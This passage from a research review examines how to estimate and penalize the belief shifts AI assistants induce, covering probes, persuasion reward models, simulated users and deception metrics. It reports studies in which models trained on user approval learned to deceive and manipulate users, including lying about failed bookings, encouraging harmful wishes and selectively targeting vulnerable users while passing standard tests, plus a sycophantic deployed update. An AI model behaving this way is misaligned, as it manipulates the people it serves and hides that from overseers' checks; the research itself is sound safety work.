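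Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Among 32 people who discussed standard debate topics, those who received more appeals to authority changed their beliefs less, and the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier study. The appeals may not have caused the smaller changes, because GPT-5 could see how people were responding and may have cited experts more often to those who resisted. A predictor could still use this pattern to judge finished conversations, but training an assistant to cite more experts might not reduce its influence.

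Linear probes are a much cheaper way to follow persuasion. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the activations of a language model, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B. From the activations $h$ at a given point in a conversation, the probe computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

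where $W$ and $b$ are learned. The result is a probability that the persuasion has succeeded. For training, the researchers used roughly 100 persuasive and 100 unpersuasive conversations, which GPT-4o had written.

They then tested the probes on dialogues in which one person asked another to donate to charity, counting a donation as success. The probes did best around the middle of the conversation, when people usually said whether they would donate. Including later turns made the probes less accurate. In one failed attempt, the estimated probability of success dropped sharply when the person refused, then rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" Prompting the same Llama model with the transcript gave a similar pattern.

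So the probes mostly recognized a decision that somebody had already put into words. That is less useful in an ordinary chat, where people seldom announce a change of belief. The probes also didn't estimate the size of the change. The test may have been too easy as well. Few of the original dialogues were unsuccessful, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more, and a probe could partly succeed by telling model-written text from human text. Probes are attractive mainly because they are fast. They use activations that a model computes anyway, so a developer could score every turn of millions of training conversations with little extra compute.

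### A reward model for persuasion

The strongest evidence that a model can forecast influence comes from an attempt to increase it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political persuasion, which were larger than the later 2026 experiments with debaters and fundraisers. *Science* published the work in December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

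The preprint's experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so their results estimate induced shifts, unlike the changes in Shen and colleagues' data. The estimated shifts were 8.6 and 11.8 points for the two versions of GPT-4o in the third experiment. In the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, compared with about 15 percent after ten months in the 2026 experiments.

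Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations, to predict the change in a participant's opinion from the conversation up to a given point. In new conversations, the assistant drafted 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

The reward model forecasts belief shifts, since it scores each reply before the user has reacted. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested it by randomly assigning people to assistants with and without it. It added 2.32 points of persuasion for open-source models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9. For models that developers such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, it produced no gain in the second experiment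 (−0.08 points) and a gain of 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may be more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to select from.

A simpler method, fine-tuning open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that many of those conversations seemed persuasive only because of errors in people's ratings, and the fine-tuned models learned to imitate them too. A model that learns the expected change from tens of thousands of conversations can average out such errors.

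The size of the gain isn't enough to work out how accurate the reward model is. Suppose that the true effects of 12 candidate replies vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and that the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. If both are normally distributed, picking the reply with the highest score gains on average

$$1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

compared with picking one at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat a whole conversation as a single choice of this kind. A gain of 2.32 points then requires $\rho\sigma \approx 1.4$. A weak estimator choosing among very different replies would produce that ($\rho = 0.3$, $\sigma = 4.7$), and so would a strong one choosing among similar replies ($\rho = 0.9$, $\sigma = 1.6$).

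### Using such an estimator to reduce influence

The same scores could also be used to pick the reply with the lowest predicted persuasion each time. Under the assumptions above, this would make the open-source models about 2.3 points less persuasive than picking replies at random. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this, but their results make it plausible that an estimator trained on many rated conversations can find less influential replies as well as more influential ones.

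Ordinary use would lack much of what made this task manageable, though. In these experiments, every assistant was assigned a fixed position on one issue, and the researchers had asked each participant about that issue. The reward model only had to score movement towards a known position. An assistant that helps someone plan a career has no assigned position and may change beliefs that nobody is tracking. An estimator trained on political persuasion may also be poor at judging the effects of advice that isn't meant to persuade.

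Selecting a reply also requires less accuracy from an estimator than applying a penalty does. To pick one reply out of 12, the reward model only has to rank them roughly correctly. A penalty subtracts the predicted shift, in points, from a helpfulness score, so the size of each prediction matters too. If an estimator doubled every prediction, the developer could correct the penalty by halving its weight. But if it exaggerated shifts on health and understated them on politics, no single weight would be right for both.

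Across these experiments, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim an assistant made. The reward model seems to favor such claims, because the open-source models made 1.15 more of them per conversation when it chose their replies, while the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Choosing the least persuasive replies would presumably lead to fewer claims, with a slightly higher share of them accurate. An assistant could thus lower its predicted influence by telling people less. That would be a loss for someone who asked a question to learn something, and the estimator's score would not reflect it.

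### From finished conversations to a new policy

Let $f(\tau)$ be the change that an estimator predicts for a transcript $\tau$. The predicted effect of a new policy $\pi$, compared with a baseline policy $\pi_0$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[f(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}[f(\tau)]$$

which is the average prediction over the conversations that $\pi$ would have, minus the same average for $\pi_0$. An estimator can be poor at judging individuals and still get this difference right. With independent errors of 20 points per conversation, the random error in an average over 1,000 conversations is only about 0.6 points.

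Averaging doesn't remove errors that differ between the policies. In Shen and colleagues' data, Llama overestimated changes more when the assistant had a harmful incentive than when it had a prosocial one. Its estimate of the difference between a harmful and a prosocial assistant would therefore be wrong however many transcripts it processed. A correlation across individuals can't reveal this problem. To find it, researchers would have to predict the average shifts caused by several policies new to the estimator, then measure those shifts in randomized experiments.

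Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained a random forest model to predict the average opinion change in each experimental condition from the assistant's underlying language model, instructions, training method and use of personal data. They then used its predictions for data held out of training to select the 500 conversations with the largest expected effect. The actual effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. In a separate analysis, the number of claims an assistant could be expected to make accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences between conditions. Influence thus looks more predictable for policies than for single conversations. But the assistant's task was to persuade in every condition, and the random forest had presumably been trained on other data from most of the same language models and instructions.

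A new version of an assistant can behave differently from earlier ones without an obvious warning. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in ways it didn't disclose. An estimator could not have predicted the difference from the model's name and instructions alone, but it might have done so from the replies, because the newer version made more claims when told to use information.

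Before a policy is deployed, however, the developer can directly generate only the assistant's side of a conversation. The transcripts that Shen and colleagues used also contained the participants' messages, and a message such as "I hadn't thought of that" partly reveals whether the person's belief changed. Without such messages, the developer can score single replies, as the reward model did, by having the new policy reply in conversations that people had with an older assistant. These scores don't show how a conversation would continue after the user answered the new reply. To estimate the effect of a whole conversation, the developer needs plausible user messages, and the obvious source is another language model.

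## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in a conversation. Developers need simulated users because a new version of an assistant produces conversations that nobody has had yet, and training requires many of them. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assembled 100,000 conversation openings to train one small assistant. One nine-minute conversation from each opening would have taken people 15,000 hours. A half-trained assistant might also mislead them, and the developer would find out only afterwards how far it had moved their beliefs.

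### How developers build and question a simulated user

The simplest simulated user is an ordinary language model with a prompt that describes a person. The description, or persona, may contain only an age and a sex, or it may also include a job, personality scores, past posts and current opinions. The model receives the conversation so far and writes the person's next message.

To measure a simulated user's belief, the developer asks it to rate a statement. Asking a real person can influence the rest of the conversation, but with a simulated user, the developer can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and continue the original without it. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked every question in a separate copy. They also ran most conversations 30 times from the same starting point to average out much of the random variation, which is impossible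 with a person. Simulated users would therefore solve several of the problems with noisy ratings, provided their ratings change the way people's do.

### Single belief changes

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared simulated users with real people one to one. They asked 391 British adults to rate a statement on each of three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments on the topic, and then rated the statement again. Six language models predicted each person's final rating from the same comments, a persona based on that person's survey answers, and the person's real initial rating.

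| Model | Average human rating minus predicted rating | p-value | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.752 | 0.82 |

Pohl and colleagues ran six tests, so they counted a bias as significant only if p was below 0.0083. By that standard, five of the six models had no significant bias. But errors in opposite directions cancel in this test. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, and its predictions were still off by 0.82 points on a scale 4 points wide. The table also has no baseline that assumes nobody changed, so it doesn't show how much the models improved on the initial ratings they were given.

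Some of the errors that cancelled were systematic. Half of the participants rated a statement in favour of the topic and the other half rated its opposite. People's support for basic income fell by similar amounts with the two wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points, but in the Gemini simulations it fell by 0.54 with the first and 0.05 with the second. A penalty based on that simulator would depend on how the developer worded the tracked statement.

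The predictions also relied heavily on the real initial ratings. In a second test, the models had to infer those ratings from the persona. They placed too few people at the extremes, and all six models' predictions of the final ratings were then significantly biased. Removing the demographic and personality details while keeping the initial ratings did not make the three models tested consistently better or worse. A developer would therefore have to collect real opinions on every tracked statement to give simulated users realistic starting beliefs.

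Even with the right starting point, simulated users changed their ratings more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models predicted too many neutral answers. This matters if a penalty depends on the size of individual shifts. In the debates with GPT-5 that Moore and colleagues ran, about half of the participants moved by about 4 points and the rest by about 44. A simulator that moved everyone by 23 points would match the average shift, but its average squared shift would be about 530 instead of about 930, so a penalty on squared shifts would be too small.

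Finally, the models couldn't predict which comments people found convincing. The correlations between their rankings and the participants' were all within 0.04 of zero. This was partly because participants disagreed with one another, so no single ranking could have matched most of them. But the models ranked the comments in much the same order whichever persona they were given.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports similar problems in a larger set of Reddit data. On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs, each with a marked and an unmarked reply to the same post. They told eight models to play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed the poster's view. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Some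 of the errors may come from the data, since a poster may never have read an unmarked reply.

The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 rated about a third of the replies successful, compared with about 80 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the prompt asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight models became harder to persuade. Switching simulators or rewording the prompt could therefore change an assistant's estimated influence considerably. Averaging several simulators may not help much, because the models' answers matched each other more than they matched people's.

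Replies with more words that were not in the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. An assistant penalized for its effect on these simulated users could therefore lower its penalty by introducing new material, which might persuade real users more.

### Errors over a whole conversation

Participants in both Reddit studies read comments rather than talking to an assistant. A conversation is harder to simulate because each reply acts on the belief left by the previous one. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" over repeated rounds. Even if the first round starts with a person's real opinion, the second starts with a simulated one, and each round can move the simulated opinions further from anything a real person would hold. Pohl and colleagues tested only one round, so this is a prediction based on how badly the models did without real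 initial ratings.

A small, regular error in a simulated user could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. Suppose a simulated user starts at 80 out of 100, and each reply pulls the rating 10 percent of the way towards 50, whatever the assistant writes. After seven replies the rating is 64, and the assistant appears to have caused a shift of 16 points. Subtracting the result of a baseline conversation removes this error only if the pull is equally strong in both conversations.

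Moore and colleagues tested simulated users over four turns. As a check, they included a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a statement was true, or that it was false. An ordinary prompted simulator moved 7.6 points more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one debate about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated user by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. The naive persuader had the second-largest effect on this simulator, ahead of four recent models. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that real people would resist mere repetition, which seems a safe assumption.

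Moore and colleagues also built a simulator that stores beliefs outside the language model. A small network holds a probability for the statement under discussion and for three or four related beliefs. After each message, a language model splits the persuader's text into separate claims, and a fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities based on which beliefs each claim bears on and how strong the claim is. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. The researchers read the belief directly from the network. The simulator's beliefs moved less in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5, and the naive persuader ranked last of the six.

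The two simulators had nearly the same accuracy when compared directly with people. The researchers started simulated users from participants' real beliefs and compared the results with those of other participants with similar starting beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the network and 14.5 for the ordinary prompted simulator, while people differed from one another by 15.1 points. The comparison covered only one statement and 76 people, so the researchers treat it as a pilot.

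The ordinary simulator did about as well as another person would have on conversations with GPT-5, but mere repetition still swayed it. The comparison couldn't reveal this weakness because GPT-5 doesn't argue by repetition. An assistant in training may well produce replies unlike any in the test, and agreement on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how the simulator would respond to them. The network does better on the repetition check, but someone has to build a separate network for each statement, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical at scale.

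### The same persona can become two people

Lin and colleagues argue that having the same simulated users talk to two assistants is not a controlled comparison, because a persona leaves most of a person unspecified and the language model fills in the rest from the conversation. Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model is more likely to portray him as a serious athlete, because people who have such conversations in its training data are often serious athletes. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may portray him as less active.

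Let $\mu_{a,a'}$ be the average final rating when assistant $a$ talks with the kind of user that assistant $a'$ brings out. The simulation measures

$$\tau^{\text{obs}} = \mu_{1,1} - \mu_{0,0}$$

which compares different people talking to different assistants. Lin and colleagues show that it equals the real effect $\tau$ plus a bias $\delta$:

$$\tau^{\text{obs}} = \tau + \delta, \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{1,1} - \mu_{1,0}) + (\mu_{0,1} - \mu_{0,0})\right]$$

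The bias is the difference in ratings between the two kinds of user when both talk to the same assistant, averaged over the two assistants. In an experiment that randomly assigns real people, the bias is zero on average.

Say that the tracked statement is "Hard training is worth the effort", with these average final ratings:

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 70 | 62 |
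| Less active people | 60 | 50 |

Suppose simulated users become athletes when they talk to the technical coach and less active people when they talk to the general coach. Their ratings are then 70 and 50, a difference of 20 points. But the technical coach raises ratings by only 8 points among athletes and 10 among less active people, or 9 on average. The other 11 points come from comparing different people. Giving both simulated users the same initial rating wouldn't fix this, because they become different people after the conversation starts.

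To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about traits that the assistant can't change, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between assistants, so do the simulated people. The measure is the total variation distance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|\,p_1(z) - p_0(z)\,\right|$$

Here $p_a(z)$ is the probability that a simulated user with a given persona answers $z$ after talking to assistant $a$, and the sum covers all possible answers. A distance of 0 means the two distributions of answers are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. If 60 percent of simulated users name one party after the first conversation and 40 percent after the second, with everyone else naming the other party, the distance is 0.2.

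Chance alone produces a positive distance, just as noisy ratings produce a positive absolute change. For a trait that splits evenly into two answers, 30 runs with each assistant would give an average distance of about 0.10 without any drift, and 5 runs would give about 0.25. Developers should therefore compare the measured distance with the value expected by chance.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated users read a leading statement about immigration and then answered a survey question about it. In the other two, they discussed a book or a film with an assistant that the researchers had told to praise or criticize it. Before any correction, most models gave noticeably different answers about fixed traits in the two conditions. Two weaker models showed little difference in the film conversations. The researchers suggest that stronger models drift more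 because they are better at inferring what sort of person would have a given conversation.

They address this by describing the simulated person in more detail. After a trial conversation, they ask the simulated user for further details, randomly pick the answers from one of the two conditions, and add them to the persona for both. They repeat the process with a new conversation until the distance is small. In the survey setting, the distance fell as they added details, and the estimated effect of the leading statement changed at first and then stabilized. In the conversations, the distance fell for many models but hardly changed for others, notably GPT-OSS-20B.

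General details such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while questions about the topic usually reduced it. This fits Pohl and colleagues' finding that a person's opinion on the topic was useful to the models but demographics were not.

Persona details about the topic under discussion carry a risk, however. One question that Lin and colleagues used to extend personas was how the user perceived immigration's effect on the local economy, and one of the leading statements was that immigrants contribute significantly to the economy. The statement might influence a real person by changing that perception. If the persona holds that perception fixed, the simulation may remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

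The check has a similar limitation when the outcome is a belief. A conversation can't change someone's race, but race may reveal little about the drift that matters. Political views would reveal more, but a persuasive assistant might change them, so a difference in those views could be either drift or the assistant's influence.

### Simulators trained to behave like users

Developers can also train a model to play users instead of prompting one. The results depend on what the training rewards, and none of the three simulators below was trained on ratings of a belief before and after a conversation.

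Zhang and colleagues based the user profiles for UserLM-R1 on Reddit users, but trained the model on generated conversations. Training rewarded the model for staying in character, reasoning soundly, giving replies that followed from its reasoning, and recognizing and countering manipulation. The tests include 220 cases in which an agent tries tricks such as false urgency, and a language model judged how well the simulated user handled them. The larger version of UserLM-R1 scored 74.5 for strategy, compared with 59.1 for the best of the other models.

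Such a simulator may be useful for training a sales agent to deal with tough customers. But this kind of reward is a problem for estimating induced shifts, because some real people fall for false urgency. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their simulator's resistance with that of people in the same situations. If the simulator resists more than people do, it will underestimate the effect of manipulative assistants, the ones a penalty most needs to catch.

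*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on what real people wrote, including news comments, book reviews and messages to chat assistants. The simulator learns to describe the user's state, including beliefs, values and emotions, before it writes a response. During training, a second language model scores how well the description fits the real response. When 111 people wrote replies to a Reddit post and compared them with simulated ones, 56 percent called the simulator's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, against 45 percent for the best alternative. The simulator did much worse on messages to chat assistants, where another model scored how closely its key points matched the real message and gave it about 6 out of 100.

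HumanLM describes a user's beliefs explicitly, but it is trained to match those descriptions to the text the person wrote. If someone writes "OK, that makes sense" out of politeness, a description of a persuaded user still fits the text. The tests compare responses and the states they appear to express, but don't measure how a person's beliefs change.

Naous and colleagues trained their simulators on about 130,000 real conversations from WildChat. At each turn, the simulator first writes a private assessment of the last reply, including a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, and then the user's next message. WildChat doesn't include these ratings, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them.

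The trained simulators predicted real users' messages far better than prompted models of the same size did. The simulators' ratings also correlated more strongly with those that people had given in 909 conversations about writing documents or learning mathematics. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted models, although the difference was not significant for the largest version. The simulated ratings then served as a reward for training an assistant.

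Of the three simulators, this one comes closest to what developers of chat assistants need, because it learned how people write to such assistants. But satisfaction ratings don't measure belief, since a user whom an assistant has misled about a tax may still be delighted with the explanation. Naous and colleagues also did not test whether their simulators' beliefs change as people's do.

### Validation before a penalty

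Before penalizing simulated shifts, a developer would need to know that they track real ones across assistants. The most direct test is to randomly assign people to several assistants, measure their beliefs before and after, and run the same assistants on simulated users who start from the same ratings. With the spread in Shen and colleagues' data, detecting 2-point differences between each of eight assistants and a control group would take about 17,000 people. That would be expensive, but the largest persuasion experiment so far had many more participants.

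The simulator should reproduce the size of the differences between assistants in how much they shift users. If it reversed the order of two assistants, a penalty would push training in the wrong direction. It should also match how shifts are spread among users, so that it doesn't replace a few large real changes with many small simulated ones. Conversations about an unrelated subject should move simulated users no more than they move real people. Checking this would expose a steady pull towards neutral answers. Questions about fixed traits could show whether each assistant had talked with the same simulated people.

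Some of the assistants should differ from those used to build the simulator, including ones that flatter, repeat themselves or leave out inconvenient evidence. Testing with Moore and colleagues' naive persuader detects simulated users who are too easily influenced. Simulated users who are too hard to influence are more dangerous for a penalty, because an assistant that influences real people but not simulated ones would go unpenalized. The developer would also have to test the finished assistant on real people, since training may have steered it towards replies whose influence the simulator misses.

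None of the simulators described here has passed such a test. In the meantime, a developer could use a simulator trained on real logs to write the user's messages, and a separate model trained on people's own ratings to estimate the shift. This would avoid treating the simulated user's answers as beliefs. The estimator would still be judging conversations with no real user whose mind could change, so its predictions would need the same comparison with people.

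## What happened when effects on simulated users entered the training reward?

If an assistant's reward depends on how users react, the assistant can raise it by changing the users, just as a recommender rewarded for engagement can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to do this by rewarding them for the approval of simulated users, with no penalty for shifting the users' beliefs or preferences. The models learned to deceive and manipulate those users.

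### Training on simulated approval

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different opening situations in total:

| Conversation | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error the user can't see | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
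| Advice on an action | Doubts about whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which normally refuses to encourage harmful behaviour. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, and the researchers labelled the conversations that pleased users most as thumbs-up and those that pleased them least as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and used the new model in the next round. The model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

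The advice conversations come closest to an induced shift. The user starts out undecided, and simulated users who take the harmful action enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training therefore rewarded the model for influencing the decision, although Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, users already wanted to do something harmful, and the model won their approval by supporting it. A penalty on belief change could miss that harm, because these users may barely have changed their minds.

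At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. The researchers then made most simulated users in therapy conversations give sensible feedback, but kept a small minority vulnerable by adding background details implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) detected no difference from the original model.

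A trial that compared average shifts could easily miss this too. If an assistant moved 2 percent of its users by 25 points and did not move the rest, the average shift would be 0.5 points. With the spread in Shen and colleagues' data, a trial would need about 30,000 people per group to detect that.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to spot.

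The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that determined what those users would approve of, so the results do not show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The 2 percent result makes this less important, because a few vulnerable users were enough to produce the behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

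The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects. The episode fits what Williams and colleagues found, but it doesn't establish that user ratings alone caused the problem.

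OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too eager to please. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Measuring long-term satisfaction could detect advice that people come to regret, but it would not detect a lasting change that users are happy with, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

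### A simulated buyer and five facts

Abdulhai and colleagues came closest to training with a shift penalty, in October 2025. They used their house-selling task, in which language models play both seller and buyer. The truth about the house can be written as five ones and zeros, which record whether it is big, has a garage, has a basement, has a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. The seller knows the truth. The buyer wants some of these features and not others, and is not told to be suspicious.

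A separate model estimates the buyer's beliefs after each message by reading the dialogue and the buyer's private information. In the researchers' worked example for this task, every estimate is 1 or 0, so a buyer who went from nearly certain to barely convinced would appear unchanged.

The researchers calculate two measures from these estimates. The first, "deceptive regret", is the size of the belief change in any direction:

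$$R_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert b_t - b_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

Here $b_t$ is the list of five beliefs after the seller's message $t$, $b_0$ is the list before the first message, and $n$ is the number of messages. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the five facts.

The second, "belief misalignment", is the change in the buyer's distance from the truth, $\phi$:

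$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

It is positive if the buyer ends up further from the truth and negative if the buyer ends up closer.

Abdulhai and colleagues compare the two measures on a dialogue with an honest seller. The buyer starts out believing that the house has everything, and the seller explains that it has no garage and no basement:

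| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Beliefs changed | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 2 |
| Reading 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reading 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Regret is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2, near the top of the 0 to 2.5 range where it mostly falls in this task. Misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. A penalty on regret would lower this seller's reward for correcting the buyer, while a penalty on misalignment would raise it.

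The researchers also don't discuss the fact that only two of the six changes in the example are corrections. The other four come from the beliefs about the backyard and the neighbourhood, which each flip to 0 and back. The seller hasn't mentioned the backyard when that belief first flips. The belief about the neighbourhood flips after the buyer says they would prefer one that isn't quiet, so the model reading the dialogue may have mistaken a preference for a belief. With only the two corrections, regret would have been about 0.67 instead of 2. Regret adds up absolute changes, so errors inflate it just as they inflate absolute differences between survey ratings.

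Misalignment uses only the first and last readings, so errors in between cancel, but an error in the last reading counts in full. In another of the researchers' examples, a charity worker hides that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. The dialogue gets a misalignment score of 0.25, which the researchers attribute to omissions like this one. But the donor had believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so leaving that belief uncorrected added nothing to the score. Part of the score came from the last reading, which recorded that the donor no longer believed the charity planned a community kitchen in Kenya, even though the worker had described the plan throughout.

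Dividing by the number of messages also creates a loophole. A seller who gives the buyer two false beliefs in two messages has a misalignment of 1. If the seller adds eight messages of small talk, the misalignment falls to 0.2, though the buyer is just as badly misled.

### Agreement with human ratings

To check the measures, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks. The other tasks were nutrition advice, charity fundraising and a negotiation over items. Belief misalignment correlated with the human ratings at 0.788, and deceptive regret at 0.738. Three measures in which a language model judged the speaker's statements directly had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672.

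With 60 dialogues, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the advantage over regret could be due to chance. Regret may do well here because large belief changes in these dialogues often came from deception. Deception would cause fewer of the large changes with an assistant that mostly teaches people things.

The comparison tests whether the measures match human judgments of deception. It provides little evidence that the measures track a listener's beliefs, because the listeners were language models and the human raters only read the dialogues.

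### Results of the training

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house-selling task and tested it on another 2,400. They first fine-tuned it to imitate dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to lower its misalignment, raise its task reward, or both. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, gave the best results for misalignment.

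| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
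| KTO, misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a 77.6 percent reduction in deception, but the percentage depends on how they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in this task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range linearly, a seller who left the buyer exactly as misinformed as before would score about 0.67. The instruction-tuned model's 0.49 would then mean that its buyers had, on average, ended up closer to the truth. The trained model would still be better, but "77.6 percent less deceptive" would describe the difference poorly.

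It's also unclear which model the comparison should start from. The main text describes training the version of Llama without instruction tuning, which scored 0.42, while the appendix describes training the instruction-tuned one. Either way, the imitation stage probably accounts for part of the gain.

The researchers say that PPO achieved this without a significant loss in task performance, but that is hard to accept because task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Rewards varied a lot between conversations (standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26), but even with only 100 conversations per model, a difference of 0.13 would be nearly four standard errors.

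But the penalty may not have caused the loss. The KTO model trained only for task reward did no better, at 0.40, so reinforcement learning may have hurt performance whatever it optimized. Testing this would have required a PPO run without the penalty. Some loss might also be acceptable, since a seller that gets viewings by misleading buyers should lose those viewings when it becomes honest.

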